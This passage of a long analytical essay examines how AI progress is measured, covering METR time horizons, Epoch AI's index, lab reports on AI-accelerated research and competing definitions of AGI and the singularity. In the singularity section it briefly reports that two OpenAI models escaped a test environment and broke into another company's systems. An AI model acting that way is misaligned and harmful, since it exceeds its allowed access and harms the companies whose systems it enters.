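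Newer data suggest that the doubling time has since shortened. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) added longer tasks and revised the doubling time for models released since 2023 to about 131 days, or 4.3 months. At that rate, the time horizon grows about sevenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old rate. A forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, estimates even faster growth from 2024 on. It predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 because companies had been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they spend on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and that share can't keep growing for long once it is large.

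At the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, about five hours. The old rate, a doubling every seven months, implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. A METR researcher made forecasts on that basis, but a month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, already found them much too conservative.

METR can no longer measure the leading models well. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. The measure therefore became less reliable when a shorter doubling time would have been most informative.

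METR also cautions that the people it times start each task without knowing the project, like new employees or freelancers, so its times are probably too long for an expert who knows it well. Its tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, but agents do worse on messier work, and considerably worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

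Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* cites simple spatial puzzles that people solve quickly but AI does not, and work that takes people very long but AI hardly any time. The pace also depends on how the models work. *Think Fast* (2026) tested models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning, and found a doubling time of 373 days, about twice the 182 days it gives for METR's agents. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the fast progress comes from models' use of written reasoning and tools rather than from better immediate answers.

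### The slope of Epoch AI's index

The points on Epoch AI's index are meant to be equal steps, so rates of improvement can be compared across periods. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward. The earlier rate depends partly on data from before 2023, which Epoch AI warns are very uncertain.

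When Epoch AI was developing the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 8 points a year is a doubling every seven and a half months, and 15 points a year is a doubling every four months. These are close to METR's old and new figures. The conversion shows the rescaling problem in two widely used measures, since a straight line on Epoch AI's graph is an exponential curve on METR's. If METR's time horizon is plotted on a logarithmic scale, the line gets steeper on both graphs.

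The size and date of the acceleration are less certain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress sped up by 90% on the index, in April 2024, but by only 40% on METR's time horizon, in October 2024. It connects both changes with the rise of reasoning models, which reason at length before answering. However, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* places the most likely break in the time horizon trend around the end of April 2024, months before OpenAI released the first such model, o1-preview. If that date is right, reasoning models can't have started the change, although the same training methods may have improved earlier models.

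A lasting increase in speed can also be hard to distinguish from a one-time jump. Suppose an index rises by 10 points every year, except for one year when a new method adds 10 extra points. Progress would seem to have doubled that year, even though the index then returns to its earlier pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* therefore fits eight different trends to the data. These include a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, which allow for both a jump and a new slope, and a line that bends only if a statistical test supports a bend. Tech Jack Solutions reports that Epoch AI found growth faster than a straight line in three of the four measures it examined. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had assumed one sudden change of speed, but notes in its list of possible improvements that real acceleration may be more gradual.

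### Cheaper computing, revenue and more frequent releases

Kurzweil's favorite measure, the amount of computing that a dollar buys, is on a ratio scale, so anyone can check whether its doubling time is shrinking. But it measures an input to AI, not what AI can do. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* notes that a model's error rate typically falls as a power of the computing used to train it. If ten times as much computing halves the error rate, the agent with a 1% chance of error per step gets to 0.5% and can finish tasks twice as long. Whether that is a large or small return on the extra computing depends on what the longer tasks are worth.

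Machines can also improve faster when the price of computing isn't falling any faster, because companies can find better training methods or spend more. Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* that Alphabet, Google's parent company, expected to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, suggests that Anthropic may have trained that model with more computing than its usual trend would predict. If so, the jump in ability could be temporary, and later models would return to a slower pace.

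Money is another ratio scale. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Most of that rise in the growth rate came from Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold a year, becoming a larger part of the total, while OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold. The growth rate of a total can rise in this way even when each company's growth rate is constant. If one company earns $100 million and triples its revenue every year, and another earns $10 million and multiplies it by ten, their total grows 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and 6.7-fold in the third.

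The frequency of releases is even weaker evidence, because a company can double its number of releases by putting out smaller improvements. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, 2026, but these were versions with different trade-offs between speed and depth, not successive generations.

More frequent releases can make steady progress look faster on a graph. Suppose a company's internal models improve by one point a month. If the company releases a model every six months, its best public model is on average three months behind its internal models. If it switches to monthly releases, the average lag drops to half a month, and the public models seem to gain an extra 2.5 points around the time of the switch. Epoch AI reduces this distortion by drawing straight lines between record-setting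 models instead of keeping the score flat until the next record.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

If AI is speeding up its own development, the companies that build it should notice first. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The Russian technology site iXBT gives the main figures in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). Google DeepMind's internal index, built from 92 tests, rose by 0.118 points a month after April 1, 2026, up from 0.091 before. This 30% increase in pace is not statistically significant, so the data are compatible with a steady rise. Argon itself scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power rather than help from AI. The report also drew on a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists.

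AI wrote more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code. However, people still had to correct or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and they remained essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong. The share of changes that the company handed entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. This can be read as rapid change, because the share grew by more than half in five months, or as slow change, because the share needing a person fell only from 92.5% to 88.1%.

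Google's models show a similar trend on Epoch AI's index. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and Argon scored 166 eleven months later, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That is about 13 points a year, slightly slower than the pace Epoch AI found for the leading models after April 2024.

The evidence from Anthropic points toward acceleration. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company from August to October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. That baseline period falls almost entirely after the break in Epoch AI's index, so this acceleration would come on top of the earlier one.

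*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that a faster increase in training computing did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but calls this estimate very uncertain.

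The result depends a good deal on how METR did the analysis. Reasonable alternatives gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). To explain the lower number, METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's older models may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

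Anthropic's employees also said they were about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model as they would have been without AI. This estimate comes from interviews and informal polls. If it is accurate, most of the added productivity did not lead to faster progress, since models improved only about twice as fast.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged slope, but he thinks the scores of Anthropic's newer internal models rule that reading out. Outside researchers who rely on public models may therefore notice an acceleration months late.

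The two companies' results conflict less than the headlines suggest. Google DeepMind's slope rose by a factor of 1.3, and METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's true figure were closer to 1.3 than to 2. The pace may also really differ between companies, or have changed since October. In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that self-improvement was driving the latest gains in its models. He could be right even if progress is not accelerating, provided research gets harder as fast as AI gets more helpful.

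### Claims that survive a change of scale

Some claims about the pace of progress depend only on the order of ability levels, so stretching or compressing the scale doesn't affect them.

| Claim | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| Machines now do better than people at a given task | Yes |
| Machines complete the tasks on a fixed list at shorter and shorter intervals | Yes, for that list |
| One group of models is six months behind another | Yes |
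| An index rises by 15 points a year, up from 8 | No |
| Models made two years' worth of past progress in one year | No |
| The doubling time of the time horizon has shrunk | Only if human working time is the right scale |

A linear takeover requires only the claim in the top row. The fixed list works because dates don't depend on the scale of ability. Suppose that machines first complete five tasks in 2016, 2020, 2023, 2025 and 2026. The intervals shrink from four years to three, two and one. Rescaling ability can't change this pattern, but choosing different tasks can. If the list contains only the tasks from 2016, 2020 and 2026, the intervals are four and six years, and progress seems to slow down. Kurzweil's chart of milestones had the same weakness. Researchers can guard against it by choosing the list in advance, though they still have to decide how far apart in difficulty the tasks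 should be.

METR's time horizon amounts to a list of this kind, with tasks that take people one hour, two hours, four hours and so on. The dates when models reach each length are facts, but whether they show acceleration depends on whether going from eight hours to sixteen takes as large a gain in ability as going from one to two. It may take less, because an agent that can notice and fix its own mistakes for eight hours may need little more ability to keep going for sixteen. The doubling time could then shrink even if ability improved at a constant rate.

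Delays are safer to compare than gains in score. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model (one whose developer lets anyone download it) scored about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. This compares two groups at the same level of ability, so the size of the steps between levels doesn't matter. The claim that Anthropic made two years of progress in one year compares the gain over one range of scores with the gain over a lower range. It holds only if a point represents the same improvement in both ranges.

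Comparing how long it takes to reach the same level of ability with and without AI would also be the best way to measure how much AI speeds up research. If Anthropic reached its October 2026 models in one year and would have needed two without AI, then AI doubled the company's speed, whichever scale is used to measure ability. But nobody can observe how long the same work would have taken without AI, so METR had to estimate AI's share from interviews, usage data and judgment.

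## What would it take to outrun all human capabilities?

Allen and Greaves's phrase "all human capabilities" leaves open whose capabilities machines have to beat, which capabilities count, and whether machines have to be as cheap and quick as people or only as good. Two forecasters who expect the same progress in AI can put the event decades apart if they answer these questions differently.

### Whose capabilities?

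A typical adult is the lowest plausible bar. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), a framework from Google DeepMind, grades AI systems by how many people they outperform. According to Morris's (2024) summary in *Levels of AGI*, a "Competent" system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" reaches the 90th, a "Virtuoso" reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

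Percentiles need only a rank order, so they avoid the trouble with scales of intelligence, but they depend on the comparison group. Suppose one adult in 500 can translate Japanese contracts into English. A system that translates them badly outperforms more than 99% of adults, yet it may be worse than every professional translator. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds that the framework still has to specify how percentiles correspond to levels.

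Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They would test ten faculties, including perception, learning, reasoning and social cognition, and report the results as a capability profile. They describe one profile that is above the human median on all ten faculties.

Most people are not above the median on all ten faculties, although such a profile sounds average. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. If scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, one in eleven would be.

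Demis Hassabis sets a much higher standard. In a January 2026 interview, which the AI critic Gary Marcus transcribed in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), he defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, "and I mean all". It would have to come up with a theory like general relativity and create a new genre of art, as Picasso and Mozart did. No single person has met this standard, as Einstein, for example, didn't create a genre of art. Hassabis reasons that because human brains have done all these things, a system as general as the brain should be able to do them too.

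People also achieve things together that none of them could do alone, so *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) compares superintelligence with organizations. To count as superintelligent, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and do so in a tenth of the time or less. Even with 10,000 experts, that means 100,000 years of expert work in one year.

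The machines' side of the comparison is just as unclear. Good wrote about one machine that surpasses every human. In a 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), AI researchers answered questions about what machines could do "collectively", so a driving system and a separate surgical robot could both count.

### Which capabilities?

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides cognition into ten abilities, based on a leading theory of human intelligence, and scores a system out of ten on each. A system that scores 100 points in total is an AGI.

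| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero at storing new memories, such as the plot of a story a user told them the day before. In April 2026, Hassabis still listed memory and continuous learning among the unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

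Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind. Hassabis includes "physical intelligence", with elite athletes as an example, and Allen and Greaves's phrase includes it too. Physical skills are among the weakest abilities of current AI, but they can improve quickly. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for the previous version, Fable 5.1.

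Some roles depend on being human. A machine might weigh evidence better than any juror, but it can't be a human juror. If such roles counted, no machine could surpass people at everything, however capable it became. Surveys of AI researchers therefore include an instruction to ignore these roles.

### On what terms?

Good's and Bostrom's definitions put no limit on cost, so a machine that outthinks everyone would qualify even if it cost a billion dollars a day to run. Employers would have little reason to use it at that price. Other definitions require machines to do work more cheaply than people do.

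This condition may delay the event less than it seems. Genewein and colleagues estimate that, on recent trends, the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a machine that costs ten times as much as an accountant for the same work would become cheaper than the accountant in under two years.

The machine would also have to be reliable. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, calls an AI "minimal AGI" if it can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. "Full AGI" would cover the whole range of human cognition, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes his test. The system must first complete a large set of typical human tasks. Teams with full access to it then spend months looking for something it can't do, and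 it passes if they find nothing. The test doesn't require a list of every human ability in advance, but the result depends on how hard the teams look.

The table lists these bars, along with one from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which METR quotes, and one from a survey of AI researchers.

| Bar | Whose capabilities | Which capabilities | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | Every person, however clever | All intellectual activities | Far better, at any cost |
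| Bostrom's superintelligence | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly better, at any cost |
| DeepMind's "Competent" AGI | The median skilled adult | Most non-physical tasks | At least as good |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI | A well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities | At least as good; speed is one of the ten |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Most people | Typical cognitive tasks | Months of searching find no weak point |
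| Hassabis's AGI | The greatest scientists, artists and athletes | All cognitive abilities, plus physical ones | As good |
| OpenAI's AGI | Humans | Most economically valuable work | Better, and highly autonomous |
| The researchers' survey | Human workers | Every task, except where being human is an advantage | Better and cheaper, without human help |
| Genewein and colleagues' superintelligence | Tens of thousands of experts over ten years | Virtually all tasks | Better, in a tenth of the time |

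### 2047 or 2116?

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the fall of 2023. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. They also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and that forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116.

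These ought to be nearly the same event, because occupations consist of tasks. A machine that can do everything a surgeon does can do the surgeon's job. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the 69-year gap, but they suggest several possibilities:

- Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider four specific ones and name another that would be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have pushed their dates back.
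- They may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".
- They may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions asked only what would be feasible.
- Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

The same gap appeared in surveys from 2016 and 2022. In the 2016 survey, researchers gave full automation of labor a 50% chance within 122 years, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

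A smaller change of wording also affected the forecasts. Some of the 2023 respondents named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave the probability for certain years, and their combined answers put the 50% point 34 years away. Differences this large suggest that many researchers had no settled view of when machines would surpass people at everything.

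The survey is now mainly of historical interest. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, or by about 2050. One such problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Genewein and colleagues already list, among AI's achievements by 2026, a proof that solutions to a version of these equations can break down in finite time. Respondents most often named occupations in computing or mathematics as among the last to be automated, but AI has since advanced especially fast in those fields.

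Recent forecasts by the heads of AI laboratories are much earlier, but they still depend on how AGI is defined. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* says that in September 2026 Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028. He had expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Hassabis said in January 2026 that AGI was five to ten years away, and in October that it was two to three. Unless forecasters repeat their definition each time, readers cannot tell how much of such a change comes from new expectations and how much from a less demanding definition.

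### The Remote Labor Index

A measure of breadth must cover many kinds of work and have a human standard for each. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork. The projects cover 23 categories, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The typical project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

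An AI agent gets the same instructions and files as the professional. Three people then compare the two results, and the agent succeeds if most of them think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. The share of successes is the automation rate.

In October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. Many of the failures were basic, such as corrupt files or a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In November, Anthropic announced a rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the rate of its own Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

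Better models account for only part of the rise. In the July tests, a second agent checked the work like a demanding client and sent it back for corrections, as 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other models.

The automation rate compares one AI with a different specialist on each project. Mazeika and colleagues did not test how many of the projects a single freelancer could do, but an animator probably couldn't match professional architects and audio engineers at their own work. Fable 5.2 may therefore already have a wider range of professional skills than almost any individual, although it still falls short of the specialists on most projects.

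A score of 100% would not mean AI could do everything, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, teamwork and projects that require contact with the client. The rate also gives every project equal weight. In the first round, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects, but these were worth $1,720 out of about $144,000, or 1.2% of the total value.

Partial credit can make AI look closer to replacing people than it is, though all-or-nothing scoring can understate its usefulness. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models partial credit on tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do. The best models met about two-thirds of the requirements. An AI that did two-thirds of every task would save people a lot of work, but somebody would still have to finish each one.

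### The last ability decides

Machines surpass people at everything only once they surpass them at the last remaining ability. If machines surpass people at 99 abilities in 2028 and at the hundredth, say folding clothes, in 2060, they don't surpass people at everything until 2060, even though the world may have been unrecognizable for decades by then.

A longer list of capabilities also makes it less likely that machines will surpass humans at all of them by a given date. Suppose there are 1,000 occupations, and each has a 99% chance of being fully automatable by 2060. If these chances were independent, the probability that all 1,000 would be automatable by then would be about one in 23,000. They aren't independent, since the same advance can help automate many occupations. This makes the combined probability higher, but it can't exceed the probability for the occupation least likely to be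 automatable.

Several definitions avoid this problem by not requiring every ability. Bostrom says "virtually all", OpenAI says "most", and the 2019 survey used more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. But these wordings don't distinguish a missing ability that hardly matters from one that undermines the others. Hendrycks and colleagues compare an AI that scores 90 out of 100, but zero for storing memories, to a brilliant colleague with amnesia who has to relearn the job every morning. They therefore recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

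Whether a gap in an AI's abilities is trivial depends on what the AI is for. An AI that can't fold clothes is still very useful to a physicist, but not to a laundry that needs clothes folded.

### People who use AI

AI also makes people more capable. Suppose a person working alone scores 60 on some task, an AI alone scores 80, and a person using the AI scores 90. The AI has outrun the unaided person, but not the person who uses it. In the extreme case that Genewein and colleagues describe, people could always match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then giving it the task.

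One solution is to compare machines with humans as of a fixed date. Genewein and colleagues allow their imaginary experts only the technology of 2010, which includes computers and the internet but not language models. The 2019 survey similarly compared machines with the median person paid to do each task in 2019. This sets a clear standard, but meeting it shows only that machines have surpassed the people of an earlier time.

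Another solution is to ask whether people still add anything. In the example, the AI would meet this standard once it scored as well alone as it did with a person's help. Genewein and colleagues consider this version but reject it, partly because people would still be needed to make the AI produce things that people find worthwhile. But it is closer to what workers want to know, since an employer has a reason to keep anyone whose contribution is worth more than their pay.

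The Remote Labor Index also has a fixed standard, because it compares AI with work that professionals have already finished. If freelancers use AI to do better work, clients may come to expect more. An agent could then score 100% on the index and still lose jobs to people who use agents.

Tests of intelligence have the same difficulty. Burnell and colleagues want to test an AI together with its built-in tools, but they acknowledge that this is like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator.

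### Do the consequences require "all"?

An AI could have some of the largest possible consequences with only one or two abilities. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) names three that deserve particular attention: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. It recommends basing policy on these rather than on AGI, since a system that can't fold clothes or drive a car might not count as AGI but could still threaten national security. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an AI able to create a pandemic, or to do all AI research by itself, could arrive before AGI. Autonomous AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, which might supply many of the missing abilities.

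Other consequences do require AI to outperform people at nearly everything. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Replacement AI" as AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and at lower cost than people, so that human labor has no economic purpose. If AI did only half of all tasks, people would still have the other half, and their wages could even rise if the remaining work became the bottleneck.

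*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that, to transform society, a technology with wide-ranging ability must also keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to complementary inventions.

A fall in price can have large effects even if no machine learns to do anything new. If costs kept falling fourfold a year, an AI project that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Genewein and colleagues compare this to the industrial revolution, because thinking that only a few organizations can now afford would become an ordinary commodity.

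## Has the singularity begun, on any of these definitions?

In 2026, several prominent people in the technology industry said the singularity had begun or was close. Few defined it, but their wording and evidence usually show which definition best fits their claims.

### The announcements

Elon Musk posted in January that the world had entered the singularity and, as Fair Observer reports, that "2026 is the year of Singularity". In July he replied "We are in the Singularity" to a post about recent advances in AI, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026). Musk gave no reason or test in either post, so neither fits one definition better than another.

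Musk was more definite in November. On the 20th, the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge announced that he and the AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. Two days later, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), Musk said that superintelligence had arrived and added, "Welcome to the Singularity". His claim fits the definition Sandberg calls the emergence of superintelligence, which is close to Vinge's. Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. LeCun was right, because the proof is a superhuman achievement in mathematics, while Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers virtually all domains of interest. His objection doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, because a machine that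 can't drive could still start one.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious in May. He said that people would look back and realize they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity", a line that opens *AI Radar #27*. "Foothills" implies that the singularity is still ahead, so this was a forecast. The phrase suggests accelerating change, but it could equally describe an approach to superintelligence.

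Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast released on July 25 that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), ABC News took him to mean that AI can now improve itself and that the resulting progress may be hard to control.

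Altman (2025) had made a milder claim a year earlier in *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", but that the world was so far much less weird than one might expect. He called AI's contribution to AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and distinguished it from a system that updates its own code without human help. He also wrote, in a line quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*, that "the singularity happens bit by bit" as people climb a long arc of exponential progress.

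Altman's essay fits Kurzweil's definition best, so Kelly's objection applies to it too, and the curve gives no reason to date the takeoff to 2025 or 2026 rather than any other year. The essay uses the phrase "event horizon", but it doesn't fit Vinge's definition because Altman goes on to predict what will happen beyond that horizon.

In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected mainly to the word "gentle", since he thinks things will go badly by default. Altman himself later sounded more worried. The Business Times' *‘Ill-advised moment’: OpenAI’s Altman rules out 2026 IPO amid AI safety fears* (2026) reports that in September he called it unacceptable to take a roughly 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade. It also reports that he supported slower AI development, which makes sense only if people still control the pace.

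Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said in March that AGI had effectively arrived, according to Shivam's *AI singularity explained*. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that he later dismissed talk of the singularity as speculative and "made up". The two statements are consistent, because AGI is a level of ability, and reaching it does not imply that a singularity will follow.

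Two later announcements came with reasons. In an August letter to investors, the payments company Stripe (2026) dated the start of the singularity to January 1 because it had seen "a large inflection in long-run trends" such as the founding of new companies. Stripe admitted that the term was fuzzy, but clearly used it in an economic sense. In October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund that "the singularity is here". In the speech, published in *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) defines the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up.

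Clark quoted Vinge in support but left Vinge's greater-than-human mind out of his own definition. His evidence consists of AI solutions to old mathematical problems, viruses designed from scratch and AI that operates laboratory equipment. He told his audience to expect science as a whole to speed up "in the coming years". If the singularity is that speed-up, Clark's examples show only that it may be on its way, not that it is "here".

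Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also mixed claims about the present and the future. He wrote in November that "superintelligence is arriving", but Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that he expected forthcoming models to be the ones that might automate AI research.

### The replies

Business Insider asked several researchers about Altman's remark, and Shivam relays their answers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought that not even Altman believed it, citing Altman's recent statement that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. This is a good argument if Altman meant self-improvement, but it is irrelevant if he meant accelerating change. Roman Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, said that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". That is true on Good's and Vinge's definitions, but on Kurzweil's,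 progress that is rapid enough is the singularity.

James Barrat, who writes about the dangers of AI, agreed with Altman because he thought the security incident showed that AI had "slipped from our control". Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the analyst Brian Jackson disagreed, saying that in a real singularity AI would also set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas these models were pursuing a task people had given them. Good's, Vinge's and Kurzweil's definitions include neither test. A perfectly obedient machine could start an intelligence explosion if its owners told it to design a better machine.

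Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined what they meant. That is a fair criticism of Musk, but not of Stripe and Clark, who made their announcements later. Marcus also said that people can still switch the systems off, and he doubted that any single moment would count as the singularity, least of all in this decade. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter agreed in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) that the singularity had not begun.

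Bostrom compared the situation to falling into a black hole. Someone who crosses the horizon can never come back but notices nothing at that moment, and people might pass a point of no return with AI in the same way. Vinge and Kurzweil had used the black hole to make a different point, that people outside can't see past the horizon.

If he is right, we can't judge whether the singularity has begun from how normal daily life seems or from an executive's sense that "this is the moment." Measurement could still help. An astronaut who knew the black hole's mass could calculate where the horizon was, and the corresponding quantity for AI is the strength of the self-improvement loop. Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of such a loop, because current systems don't keep learning from experience. He compared using them to working with a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job.

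### Five definitions against the evidence

The table splits self-improvement in two, because its weak and strong forms give different answers.

| Definition | What would count as meeting it | Late 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement, weak form | AI does a large share of the work that produces better AI | AI writes most of the code at leading companies and leads some of the research | Yes |
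| Self-improvement, strong form | AI designs its successors without people, and progress keeps getting faster until it reaches superintelligence | People still direct the research, and one company's models improve about twice as fast as before | No |
| Failed prediction | Well-informed forecasts of major events do no better than guesses | Forecasters have badly underestimated AI in some fields, but trends still help | No |
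| Acceleration | Change is too fast for unaided people to follow | A huge backlog of unread AI proofs in mathematics, and mixed evidence on the overall pace | Perhaps in mathematics |
| Explosive economic growth | Growth rises far above its usual rate and keeps rising | AI has had a small effect on output | No |
| Superiority in all capabilities | Machines do better than people at everything on a reasonable list | Superhuman at some tasks, worse than most people at others | No |

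#### How much AI research AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet". Anthropic has also published detailed figures on AI's share of its research. As of June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its systems, up from low single digits before early 2025, according to Scientific American. The average engineer shipped eight times as much code per quarter as between 2021 and 2025.

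Code is only part of research, and eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much progress. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. On the first measure, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as Campbell reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026).

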